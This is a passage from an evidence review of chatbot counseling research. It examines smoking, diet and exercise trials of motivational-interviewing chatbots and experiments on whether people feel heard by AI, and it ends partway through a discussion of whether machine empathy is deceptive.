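In the second experiment, the Tilburg group replaced the neutral version with one that used confrontational counseling, which is much less like MI (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*). In this older style from alcoholism treatment, the counselor presses clients to face the harm they are doing. Roby still chose from replies written by people, but software trained on conversations from the first experiment now interpreted what smokers typed.

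The confrontational version expressed concern about how much the person smoked and gave them facts and advice they had not asked for. If someone said that smoking only at parties did little harm, it gave evidence against this. The MI version reflected people's worries, asked what strengths had helped them through earlier attempts to quit, and told those who weren't ready that the choice was theirs. Both versions asked about past attempts and invited people to set a date for the next one.

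The researchers analyzed 229 smokers, 112 with the MI version and 117 with the confrontational one. This time the styles were clearly different: the MI version scored 3.77 for being MI-like and the confrontational one 3.21. The table below gives the MI version's advantage in both experiments, calculated from the published averages and expressed in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

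| Rating after the second session | MI over neutral (2022) | MI over confrontational (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | Not measured | 0.56 |
| Therapeutic alliance | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Engagement | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Intention to quit | No significant difference | 0.12 |
| Confidence of resisting a cigarette | Not measured | −0.09 |

Taken together, the six outcomes differed significantly between the groups, and the chatbot's style accounted for about 12 percent of the variance. He and colleagues conclude that MI improved the experience of using the chatbot, but they found no additional support for it as a way to motivate quitting. Their follow-up analysis of which ratings mattered most is hard to interpret because it gives engagement and satisfaction opposite signs, even though the MI version scored higher on both. The averages in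 the table are a safer guide and support He and colleagues' conclusion.

Some of MI's advantage probably came from people disliking confrontation. The two MI versions received similar empathy ratings (3.46 in the first experiment and 3.59 in the second), while the comparison version's rating fell from 3.35 when it was neutral to 2.94 when it was confrontational. Engagement followed a similar pattern, but on alliance the MI version improved more than the comparison version declined. The experiments used different participants and software, so this comparison is only suggestive.

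The conclusion about motivation may be slightly too pessimistic. Both groups' motivation to quit averaged 5.3 out of 10 before the conversation and 5.7 after the first session. After the second session it averaged 6.3 in the MI group and 5.9 in the confrontational group, a significantly larger rise for MI (p = .007). But this analysis was exploratory, and the preregistered comparison used only the final scores. The exploratory analysis also leaves out people who did not finish, who were 33 of the 145 assigned to the MI version and 25 of the 142 assigned to the confrontational one. If those who dropped out of the MI version were the least motivated smokers, that group's average would be inflated.

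The researchers also interviewed eight people from each group. Many had expected a lecture, and some were pleasantly surprised even by the confrontational version. MI users more often valued being made to think about their own habits. One was struck by a question about how she had felt when she last quit smoking, and thought that maybe she should quit again. Users of the confrontational version more often found its facts useful, though a few felt coerced. Across both groups, more people wanted additional information than thought they had received the right amount.

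He and colleagues note a similar pattern in the few studies that compared the two styles with human counselors. Clients resisted MI less and were more satisfied with it, but it did not significantly reduce drinking or drug use.

### How much the null results establish

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a useful one. In the second experiment, the MI group's final intention to quit was 0.35 points higher than the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 1.1. The MI group's intention rose by about 1 point during the experiment, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for MI to a benefit as large as that entire rise.

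The first experiment is more informative about motivation because it compared how much each person changed. Its published statistics imply that MI altered the rise in motivation by no more than about half a point in either direction. This makes a large effect of the MI script unlikely, at least in students after two short sessions. A small effect could easily have gone undetected. The experiment had enough participants to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations 80% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.2 as reliably by comparing final scores would have required nearly 800 people.

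The sessions may also have been too short. Each lasted about five to ten minutes, and trials with human counselors suggest that longer MI often works better. The Tilburg group later followed smokers for five weeks with an improved chatbot. *Chats for change*, a thesis from the project, reports that 18.6 percent abstained continuously. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether MI was responsible.

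The participants were an odd group for testing a treatment for ambivalent smokers. They were students taking part for course credit who smoked about five cigarettes a day and, in the second experiment, were only slightly dependent on nicotine. Many were already thinking about quitting and may have got more from practical advice, which the confrontational version gave. Heavier smokers with less interest in quitting might respond differently to both styles.

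Roby's scripted replies could explain the lack of effect on empathy, but they explain the lack of effect on motivation less well. Roby gave the same reflection to everyone who chose the same kind of answer, whether or not it fitted. In the study by Brown and Kumar, smokers rated the last version with generated reflections significantly higher for empathy than the version that replied "Thank you" (36.2 compared with 31.5 out of 50), but the gains in confidence did not differ significantly. Better reflections therefore seem to make people feel more understood, but there is much less evidence that they bring people closer to quitting.

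The simplest explanation is that being asked about smoking caused most of the rise in motivation. Both Roby experiments fit this explanation, since motivation rose whatever the chatbot's style, but they cannot test it because every participant was asked about smoking. Some of the rise could also come from students reporting what they thought the researchers wanted. Regression to the mean is less of a worry than in the MIBot study, because the Tilburg group did not select people for low motivation. Separating the effect of being asked about smoking from these other effects would require a third group that rated its motivation twice and talked about something else in between.

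### The same test with language models

Roby belongs to an earlier generation of chatbots. LLMs make this kind of experiment easier, since researchers can change the counseling style by changing the instructions, without changing the model.

In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) compared two chatbots built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The baseline used a plain prompt. The other, CounselLLM, used a counseling prompt and was meant for people who know their diet is poor but have not decided to change it. Twenty-four such people talked to both versions for about ten minutes each, in varying order and about different dietary problems.

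Their intention to make an immediate change rose after both conversations, but significantly more after CounselLLM. The difference between the two rises accounted for about 6 percent of the total variance in the intention ratings, which includes differences between people (a generalized η² of .064). Their knowledge and their views of the risks and benefits stayed about the same, so the model had apparently not persuaded them with new facts. What they said during the conversation changed as well:

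| Participants' statements in the last third of the conversation | Baseline | CounselLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to change | Not reported | 19 |
| Sustain talk | 20 | 0 |

This result is more favorable to MI than that of either Tilburg experiment, but it does not test MI alone. The counseling prompt also contained a persona, dietary guidelines, a theory of the stages people go through when they change, and 20 examples from real counseling sessions. Participants also complained that the baseline wrote long, technical paragraphs, lost track of the conversation and asked too few follow-up questions. Some of CounselLLM's advantage may therefore come from being easier to talk to.

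The researchers tested the parts of the prompt separately in an earlier experiment with written scenarios. They counted how often each reply encouraged the person to consider how a healthier diet would fit their self-image. The average was 0.52 for the plain model and no higher after they added the persona, the knowledge of MI and diet, and the theory of stages. It rose to 1.52 when they added the examples, so showing the model good counseling changed its replies more than describing it did. But Bak and colleagues tested only the complete prompt on people, so nobody knows which parts raised the participants' intentions.

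CounselLLM also deliberately made people uncomfortable. Its prompt told it to have them consider the harm their habits might do, partly to offset LLMs' tendency to agree with users. One participant found it uncomfortable to be asked how a sugar addiction fitted the kind of person they wanted to be, but said the question made them take the problem more seriously. MI counselors also draw attention to conflicts between what people value and what they do. When a chatbot does this, it matters whether the values came from the user or the prompt.

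Intentions stated minutes after a conversation say little about what people will eat. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, ran a seven-week randomized trial in which people logged their meals, and 81 of the 87 who started it finished. All of them used a chatbot that analyzed their food diaries, in one of three versions:

| Group | Written summaries of the diary | LLM rewords the messages | LLM counseling | Participants |
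|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | No | No | 26 |
| Rephrased | Yes | Yes | No | 27 |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | 28 |

Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of more varied wording, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of counseling. The counselor was a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on replies to people's dietary struggles. If someone wrote that they ate more because of stress, it first reflected this back, checked that the reflection was accurate, and tried again if it wasn't. It then offered comfort and a more positive way to see the problem, and asked permission before suggesting a next step. Li and colleagues do not call this MI, but reflecting first and asking permission to advise are both MI skills.

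Neither feature brought a consistent benefit. The full group moved 3.3 percentage points closer to its calorie targets, compared with 1.1 for the rephrased group and 0.6 for the baseline, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only one of 18 comparisons covering calories and five nutrients was significant, about as many as chance would produce. Mood did not improve significantly either. The full group used the chatbot on more days than the baseline group, but the chatbot also reminded the full group about the counseling every Friday.

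Before the trial, people shown the original and reworded messages side by side had preferred the reworded ones about 65 percent of the time. That preference did not lead to more use of the chatbot or a better diet. Some participants liked the counselor's supportive tone, but others found the advice generic or felt that the comforting delayed a useful answer. One objected to being told that snacking can fuel the body, which might encourage the habit they were trying to break. The counselor had no access to the food diary, so it could not connect a person's complaint with what they had eaten.

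This trial had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also used Llama 3 8B, which is much weaker than the models people use in late 2026. The results are a reason not to assume that messages people prefer will change what they do, but they do not show that a better counselor would fail.

A newer experiment used the same method to test several features of a goal-setting chatbot separately. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 people to five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions about a personal goal and a plan for reaching it. The second used a script to lead people through the task step by step. Of the other three, one added examples suggested by an LLM, one added LLM feedback on what the person had written, and one added both.

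The guidance and the feedback helped people write better goals and plans, but the suggestions had no effect on the main measures of quality. A developer who tested only the fifth chatbot against the simplest one could have credited the suggestions with an improvement they did not cause. None of the features increased people's commitment to their goals or their intention to act on their plans. The experiment averaged a little over 100 people per chatbot, so it could have missed small effects. The chatbots did not use MI, so the experiment does not show whether reflections would have done better.

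## The Hong Kong trial: twelve weeks of automated counseling in primary care

*Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (May 2026) tested whether people do better with an MI chatbot than without one, whereas the Tilburg experiments compared two ways for a chatbot to talk. A team led by Chetwyn Chan at the Education University of Hong Kong ran the trial with 627 adults aged 45 to 75 who had high blood pressure or diabetes, or were at risk of either.

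This was a pragmatic trial, run under the ordinary conditions in which people would use the treatment. Chan's team recruited members of three community health centers and randomly assigned them to 12 weeks with the chatbot on top of their usual care, or to usual care alone. Both groups came from the same centers and filled in the same questionnaires. Regression to the mean and the effect of answering questions about one's habits, neither of which the MIBot study could rule out, should therefore have affected both groups about equally.

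### Counseling by multiple choice

The chatbot is a phone app and is much simpler than MIBot. According to the trial's public registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2023), it offers short conversations over 90 days, mixing health messages with questions about diet and exercise. Users answer by choosing from a list. The design draws on change talk and on Basic Psychological Needs Theory, which holds that people keep up a behavior more easily if they feel they chose it, are good at it and connect with others through it. The Hong Kong journalist 陳 (2026), in *教大研發手機程式助建立健康習慣*, describes the app as an electronic health coach that encourages users to set small goals, so it seems to cover some planning too.

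Another copy of the registration, MedPath's *Health in Mobile*, lists the faults the team saw in earlier remote versions of MI. People lost interest in long programs, there were technical problems with delivering messages, and the materials were too simple. Oversimplification is hard to avoid with multiple choice. In MI the client is supposed to voice the arguments for change, but someone who taps "I'd have more energy" is expressing a reason to exercise that the developer thought of.

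Multiple choice also lets the developer steer users in a way a human counselor can't. If every answer on the screen is a reason to walk more, users can't say that they like their evenings on the sofa, as they could to a counselor. The health centers' members had at least agreed to join a program for healthier habits, so the direction of the steering wasn't hidden.

### The size of the effect

After 12 weeks, the app group's physical activity had improved by 576 MET-minutes a week compared with usual care. A MET, or metabolic equivalent, is the rate at which the body uses energy at rest. Walking uses energy about 3.3 times as fast, so it counts as 3.3 METs. MET-minutes combine the intensity of an activity with the time spent on it:

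MET-minutes per week = METs × minutes per day × days per week

The trial measured activity with the short form of the International Physical Activity Questionnaire, which has standard values for three levels of intensity:

| Activity | METs | Minutes a week needed for 576 MET-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.3 | 175 |
| Other moderate activity | 4 | 144 |
| Vigorous activity | 8 | 72 |

A 25-minute walk every day comes to 3.3 × 25 × 7 = 578 MET-minutes a week, almost exactly the reported gain. Brisk walking uses about 4 METs, so a little over 20 minutes a day would produce the same gain.

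This is a large effect. The app group's gain nearly equaled the World Health Organization's recommended minimum for adults, which is 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, or 600 MET-minutes.

The change in diet was much smaller. The app group ate 0.27 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day, about two more a week. It also gained 0.95 points on a measure of committed action (how consistently people act on their goals), but a point on that scale has no everyday equivalent.

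The team also ran subgroup analyses, which it describes as exploratory. Participants who were inactive at the start gained 537 MET-minutes. That would be a large weekly increase for someone who hardly moves, but it is slightly less than the average gain for all participants, so it gives no reason to think that the app adds more activity for inactive people. Among participants with high blood pressure, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell by 5 millimeters of mercury, which would be medically useful if it lasted.

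### Reported activity and real activity

The activity figure comes from a questionnaire on which people recalled how much time they spent on vigorous activity, moderate activity, walking and sitting. Both groups presumably misremembered, and errors that affect both equally cancel out. But only one group had spent 12 weeks discussing exercise with an app, which could have changed how they described their activity.

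Suppose someone gardens for 144 minutes a week. Before the trial they call it moderate, which gives 4 × 144 = 576 MET-minutes. Three months later they think of it as proper exercise and call it vigorous, which gives 8 × 144 = 1,152. Their recorded activity has risen as much as the average app user's, although they haven't done anything differently.

The trial was also open-label, so participants knew which group they were in, and those with the app knew what the researchers hoped to see. The registration describes the investigators and the staff assessing outcomes as blinded, but this does little to prevent bias when participants assess their own activity. It also describes the control group as a waiting list, whose members would get the app later. Some of them may have put off changing their habits until then, which would make the app seem more effective than it is.

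The drop in blood pressure is the most interesting result in the trial because blood pressure is harder to exaggerate. It is also among the least certain, since it comes from one subgroup in an exploratory analysis. A change in medication could also have lowered blood pressure, for instance if daily health messages reminded people to take their tablets.

Other automated coaches have produced smaller gains in activity. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a 12-week study of Paola, a virtual coach built on IBM's Watson software. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* gives these results for its 81 participants:

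| Measure | Change after 12 weeks with Paola |
|---|---|
| Physical activity | 110 more minutes a week |
| Mediterranean diet score | From 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Weight | 1.3 kg lower |
| Waist | 2.1 cm smaller |

Paola's study had no control group, so its 110 minutes include whatever change would have happened anyway. The Hong Kong gain, after subtracting the control group's change, is equivalent to 144 minutes of moderate activity. It would be surprising if a multiple-choice app really did so much better, although the two studies recruited different people and may have measured activity differently. According to the review, larger controlled studies of digital coaching have been less encouraging than Paola's, and an earlier review of nine studies of behavior-change chatbots also reached cautious conclusions.

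### The 167 people missing from the analysis

The team analyzed 460 of the 627 people it had randomized (73 percent) and calls this a modified intention-to-treat analysis. A full intention-to-treat analysis includes everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the treatment, because leaving people out can undo the balance that randomization created.

An invented example shows how. Two groups of 100 people each contain 50 who are keen to exercise and 50 who are reluctant. Over three months the keen ones add 1,000 MET-minutes a week and the reluctant ones add nothing, with or without an app. The average gain is 500 in both groups. Now suppose that 40 of the reluctant people with the app get tired of its messages and leave the study, while everyone in the control group stays:

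| Group | Keen | Reluctant | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 50 | 10 | 50,000 ÷ 60 = 833 |
| Control | 50 | 50 | 50,000 ÷ 100 = 500 |

In this example, the app seems to add 333 MET-minutes although it did nothing, and the study lost only 20 percent of its participants. The example is extreme, since reluctant people in a control group drop out too. If both groups in Hong Kong lost similar people at similar rates, the missing 27 percent would have caused little bias in the comparison. A milder assumption is that the app worked as reported for the 460 and had no effect on the other 167. The average gain for everyone would then be 576 × 460 ÷ 627 = 423 MET-minutes, or about 18 minutes of walking a day.

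The team also found larger effects among people who used the app as intended, and suggested that this reflects a dose–response relationship, with more use producing more benefit. But motivation could produce the same pattern, since people who open a health app every day for three months are probably also more likely to take up walking. In drug trials, patients who take their placebo faithfully often do better than those who don't. A fair test would compare the app's regular users with people in the control group who would have used it regularly, but nobody can tell who those people are.

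### Thirty-six primary outcomes

Researchers normally register one or two primary outcomes, the results by which they agree in advance to judge the trial. This stops them from measuring many things and reporting whichever came out well. The Hong Kong registration lists 36 primary outcomes, made up of 12 questionnaires each given at the start, after three months and after nine months. The questionnaires cover activity and eating, as well as readiness to change, motivation, mood, anxiety, depression, quality of life and satisfaction with life.

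If the app had no effect and the 12 questionnaires were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at three months would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, at the usual 5 percent threshold. The chance of two or more would be 12 percent, and lower if both had to favor the app. Several of the questionnaires give more than one score, which raises these chances. Luck could therefore easily explain one good result, but it is a less convincing explanation for gains in both activity and diet.

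Committed action and blood pressure are not among the 36, although the registration does mention that the team was collecting blood pressure data.

The team submitted the registration on June 29, 2023, 87 days after the trial began, when the earliest participants could have been close to finishing. The team planned to recruit 1,600 people, three quarters of them for the app group, but randomized 627. Neither fact means anything improper happened, and a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise without pushing it in the app's favor. But the registration protects readers less against selective reporting than one with a single primary outcome, submitted before the first participant joined.

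### MI, reminders or attention

Even if the app made people more active, the trial can't show that MI was the reason. The app group also received daily messages, health information, encouragement to set goals and three months of attention, none of which the control group received from the researchers. In the Tilburg experiments, which held most of these factors constant, the MI style itself added little to people's motivation.

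Another Hong Kong trial suggests that regular messages can have a similar effect without MI. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a digitally augmented general health promotion intervention on abstinence*, recruited 572 adults who had been to a hospital emergency department with a minor problem and had at least one unhealthy habit, such as smoking, drinking heavily, eating badly or not exercising. Everyone received brief advice by telephone, and half also received weekly WhatsApp or WeChat messages for six months. The script for this group's call included warning and advising, which is close to what MI counselors are taught not to do.

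After six months, 30.1 percent of the group with messages reported giving up at least one unhealthy habit, compared with 19.9 percent of the others. The clearest improvement was in physical inactivity (31.7 percent compared with 16.2 percent). These results are also self-reported, and Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who changed, so they can't be compared with the 576 MET-minutes. But the results make it plausible that regular contact from a health service accounts for much of the app's effect.

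Researchers can control for this by giving the comparison group an app as well. In *Feasibility of the “LvL UP” trial*, a pilot study of a lifestyle coaching app, the control group's app looked identical but only asked about mood every two or three days. The group also received public health information by WhatsApp. If people with the full app did better, neither the information nor the habit of opening an app would be likely to explain it. The pilot also kept human MI for people whom the app had not helped. Some of them had WhatsApp sessions of 30 to 40 minutes with a trained coach, who received weekly feedback from a certified MI practitioner. A health service might prefer this to choosing between software and counselors, because it saves the expensive help for those who need it.

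A trial of Bloom, an exercise app with an LLM coach, came closer to isolating the effect of the conversation. Researchers at Stanford University gave 54 people either Bloom or a version of the app without the LLM, and tracked their activity with wearable devices. People with the coach came to believe more strongly that exercise was good for them, but they weren't clearly more active than the others. If the researchers had measured only beliefs, they could have reported a success. However, with so few people, the trial could have missed a useful difference in activity.

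Few trials in this field measure behavior, and only three of the 15 studies reviewed by Karve and colleagues reported substantial behavior change. The Hong Kong trial is therefore valuable despite its faults. Repeating it with step counters and a control app would be more informative than another study of intentions.

### Six months after the app ended

The Hong Kong team reports that the effects lasted until the nine-month follow-up, about six months after people had finished using the app. In the emergency department trial, by contrast, the effects weakened once the messages stopped. At 12 months, the group that had received messages was no longer clearly more likely to have given up at least one unhealthy habit, although its members were still more likely to have reduced the number they had.

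MI theory would predict this contrast, since people who act for their own reasons should need fewer reminders. But the waiting list could also explain it. According to the registration, the control group would start using the app "after the completion of the e-MI group" (e-MI is the team's name for the program), which could mean after three months or after nine. If it meant three, both groups had used the app by the nine-month follow-up, so the trial could show that the first group kept its gains but not that it would have been worse off without the app.

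Lasting gains would also be mildly reassuring about dependence, because people would have kept up their new habits without the app. The team reported no serious adverse events, and its questionnaires on anxiety and depression could have detected some kinds of harm. None of the 12 questionnaires covered whether people had come to rely on the app or missed it when it stopped. People seem unlikely to get very attached to a few multiple-choice questions a day, but they might get attached to an LLM they can talk to about anything at any hour.

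## Experiments on feeling heard by a machine

The chatbots described so far aimed to get people to smoke less, eat better or exercise more. Active listening, by contrast, succeeds if the speaker feels heard, meaning understood, accepted and valued, whatever they do next. Chatbots are good at producing this feeling. It is less clear how the feeling changes when people know that a machine is replying, and psychologists disagree about whether a machine should try to produce it at all.

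### Separating the author from the label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a reply and who the reader thought had written it. This design separates two reasons people might feel less heard by a chatbot than by a person. The chatbot's words may be worse, or people may discount them because they came from a chatbot.

First, 501 people described a complicated situation in their lives. Then either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply meant to make the person feel understood. The researchers kept the AI replies to about the median length of the human ones. Later, 456 of the original participants came back and read one reply. The researchers told some that a person had written it and others that Bing Chat had, regardless of the real author. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much the reply made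 them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The average of the six ratings was the score for feeling heard.

A Korean-language statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reruns the analysis on the published data and compares all four combinations. The table below sets the honestly labeled human reply at 0 and gives the others as differences in standard deviations:

| | Reader believes a person wrote it | Reader believes AI wrote it |
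|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0 | −0.51 |
| Bing Chat wrote it | +0.45 | −0.08 |

Bing Chat's words did better than the human ones under either label, and the AI label lowered the score of either author's words by about half a standard deviation. There was no sign that the label hurt Bing Chat's replies more than human ones, so the two effects can simply be added. On the seven-point scale, having Bing Chat as the author was worth 0.57 points and the AI label cost 0.68:

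0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11 points

−0.11 ÷ 1.36 (the standard deviation within groups) = −0.08 standard deviations

When the labels were honest, people felt about equally heard by Bing Chat and by a person. Wakslak says in the university's announcement, USC (2024), that the effects "essentially cancel each other out". The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.34 to 0.20, so either Bing Chat or the human writers could have a modest advantage. The human writers were also untrained strangers writing a single message, a much lower standard than a close friend or a counselor.

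The label mattered more for some judgments than for others:

| Rating (1 to 7) | Effect of Bing Chat writing the reply | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was accurate | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| I felt heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| I felt connected to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

This pattern makes sense because readers can check for themselves whether a reply sums up what they said, but how connected they feel depends on who they think wrote it. According to USC, people who already liked AI penalized replies less for being labeled as AI.

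A high score for feeling heard doesn't necessarily mean good listening. Two of the six ratings measure feeling validated and affirmed, so a reply that takes the writer's side should do well. Bing Chat readily took sides. When one participant complained about a cousin, it answered that the cousin needed to take some responsibility, although it had heard only one side. Its replies were also formulaic. Of the ten that the course prints, eight begin with some version of "that sounds like a very difficult situation". *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) likewise reports that AI's empathic replies are well liked but formulaic. Readers who see only one reply can't notice the formula, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening presumably would.

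### What people discount, and what they choose

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, and the researchers varied only whether they attributed it to a person or an AI. People found the same words more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. This held across reply lengths, response delays and language models.

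Rubin and colleagues divide empathy into understanding a person, feeling with them and caring about them. The label effect came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. Participants also rated replies presented as human lower if they suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped. In *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, published by British Friends of the Hebrew University, Perry warns that messages between people may start to feel hollow as everyone assumes that AI wrote them, which would harm even people who never use machine empathy.

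These findings are fairly encouraging for a chatbot that mostly reflects. A reflection such as "You hardly slept" shows understanding without claiming to share the feeling or to care, so an AI label should weaken its effect less than that of "I'm so sorry". Rubin and colleagues did not test reflections specifically, but the accuracy ratings in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment are consistent with this.

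In most of this research, the experimenters decide whose reply people get. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose and labeled every reply truthfully. The AI was GPT-4o. The human authors differed from study to study:

| Study | Human authors | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead on the seven-point scale |
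|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 people) | Research assistants | 57% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2 (196 people) | Research assistants | 58% | 0.84 (feeling heard) |
| 3 (195 people) | Crisis responders and highly rated amateurs | 62% | 0.21 (feeling heard) |
| 4 (148 people) | Paid volunteers, replying to participants' real experiences | 58% | 0.26 (feeling heard) |

People preferred a human and then felt more heard by the AI, which Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. The preference was mild, though, since more than a third of choices went to the AI in every study. The AI's lead also shrank sharply when the human replies were better written. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have chosen the AI when it suited the situation, which would raise its ratings. That could be one reason the AI came out ahead here but only matched humans in the experiment with Bing Chat,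 though GPT-4o also wrote better than Bing Chat.

In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of replies about verbal harassment, participants felt more heard by LLM replies (5.43 out of 7) than by replies from human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39). Experts may be better at things they can't do in a single written message, such as asking a good question and using the answer.

### Live conversation

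The AI's advantage mostly disappears in real-time exchanges, which are closer to how people use chatbots. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of people who had been through a minor unpleasant encounter, such as rudeness from a stranger.

The first two studies were simulations, and they found a benefit from labelling support as coming from an AI. Participants imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them, wrote about it and then all heard the same recorded message of support. In the first study, those who thought the message came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 compared with 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73). People who are ashamed of what they have to say might therefore find it a relief to talk to a machine that they presume has no opinion of them.

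The benefit was less clear when people had real partners. In the third study, 448 people exchanged one message each way with GPT-3.5 Turbo or another person. Those who wrote to the AI again feared judgment less, but their mood, anxiety and stress were no better. In the sixth, 401 people chatted freely with GPT-4o or a person, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how effective they thought the support was. Raveendhran and Foulk emphasize an indirect effect, in which AI lowers the fear of judgment and people who fear judgment less feel better. If the groups still end up equally well off, either this effect is small or talking to a person has some other benefit that offsets it.

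They also found that AI exceeded people's expectations of empathy by more than humans did, but this doesn't mean that AI was more empathic, because people expected less of it. Before one of the chats, participants rated the capacity for empathy they expected at 2.8 out of 7 for AI and 6.2 for humans. A reply that everyone rates 6 would therefore far exceed expectations if it came from a chatbot and fall slightly short if it came from a person, even though it is equally empathic in both cases.

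The AI label usually lowers ratings, but the fifth study found the opposite. All 294 participants chatted with GPT-4o, though some believed they were talking to a hotline worker. Those who knew it was an AI found the support more effective (3.00 compared with 2.59). Low expectations may have helped, or some of the others may have doubted that a hotline worker would write like GPT-4o. Rubin and colleagues found that this kind of suspicion lowers ratings.

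The paper came out in September 2026, but both of its models are much weaker than current ones. Newer models may be better at active listening, but they may also have raised people's expectations, which would make pleasant surprises rarer.

### Short-term loneliness

Feeling heard might matter because it makes people less lonely. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested this with companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. They compared whether any relief came from feeling heard or from the chatbot performing well, meaning that it replied promptly, kept track of the conversation and showed knowledge of the subject. They expected feeling heard to matter more, because loneliness often comes from a lack of emotional support.

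According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness temporarily, in single sessions and in a week-long study, and feeling heard drove the effect. It helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-focused AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The comparison with journaling suggests that the benefit does not come only from putting one's troubles into words.

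The evidence that loneliness fell is stronger than the evidence that feeling heard caused the drop. Researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot, but they can't directly control whether those people feel heard. People who felt less lonely for another reason, such as having company for a while, might then report that the chatbot had listened well.

The Bing Chat experiment partly tests whether feeling heard reduces loneliness. It randomly assigned each message's author and label, and each changed how heard people felt by about half a standard deviation. If feeling heard reduces loneliness, loneliness should have changed too, but it did not change detectably with either. A single message may be too little to make anyone less lonely, so this doesn't refute De Freitas and colleagues. But it suggests that the back-and-forth of a conversation matters, not just the feeling that a good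 reply produces. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment consistent with this, in which people benefited from 25 minutes of talking about their emotions whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

None of this shows that companions reduce loneliness over months, when time with a chatbot could start to replace time with people.

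### Whether machine empathy is empty

Wenger and colleagues summarize a dispute in which their own co-author Michael Inzlicht takes one side and Anat Perry, who worked on the Rubin studies, takes the other. Perry's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Full empathy means understanding someone, sharing their feelings and caring what happens to them.
2. Sharing and caring take effort, and a listener can decline to make it.
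3. A listener who makes the effort therefore shows the speaker that they matter to someone.
4. A language model has no feelings to share, no concern for the speaker and no comparable effort to make.
5. Its empathic words therefore cannot show the speaker that they matter to it.

Garriy Shteynberg and others add that such words may be deceptive as well as empty, because they look like evidence of care.

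Inzlicht and his colleagues start from the person receiving the empathy:

1. What matters to someone in distress is whether they end up feeling comforted, understood and cared for.
2. AI can produce those feelings, even in people who know what it is.
3. Human empathy is scarce and partial. People tire of giving it, avoid it, and offer more of it to those they love than to strangers.
4. A model does not tire, and it is available to almost anyone at any hour.
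5. Machine empathy is therefore valuable, above all where no person is available.

Perry's claim about effort has some support. In the second study by Wenger and colleagues, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. But participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have meant only that such a reply would take a person a lot of work. If they really saw effort in text that took the model almost no effort to produce, people respond to machine empathy more warmly than Perry's argument suggests. However, that would strengthen the charge of deception, because they would be responding to apparent care that was not real.

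Inzlicht's weakest premise is that the recipient's feelings are what matters. People chose human empathy more often than not, and in the Rubin studies some were willing to wait days or weeks for it, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. A general dislike of algorithms could explain this, but so could a desire to know that someone cares, and not only to feel as if someone does. Most people would want to be told if a chatbot had written a friend's comforting letter, even though the news would make them feel worse.

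Both arguments can be right, but about different needs. Someone who can't sleep after a bad day may only want to calm down, and a chatbot can help with that. Someone who believes that nobody cares about them needs evidence that somebody does, which a chatbot cannot supply. In *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer worries that a chatbot could leave texters feeling that "there's no person in the world who actually cares about them". Volunteers naturally believe in the value of their own work, but this fear follows from Perry's argument.

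Other people get real comfort from a chatbot without being fooled. A ChatGPT user in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* felt "cared for and listened to" while knowing that no human was there. Machine empathy becomes deceptive when the comfort depends on a false belief about the machine, so the chatbot's wording matters a great deal because it can create such beliefs.

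### Whether "I hear how hard this is" is a false statement

Suppose a model says this to someone who is caring for a sick parent. The sentence can carry three claims:

- **The message got through.** "I hear you" is an idiom that people use in text messages too, so the lack of ears doesn't matter. If the model has correctly taken in what the person wrote, this claim is true.
- **The model knows how hard it is.** It can infer from the details that the situation is hard. But "how hard" also suggests knowing what such exhaustion is like, which nobody has good grounds to say of a language model.
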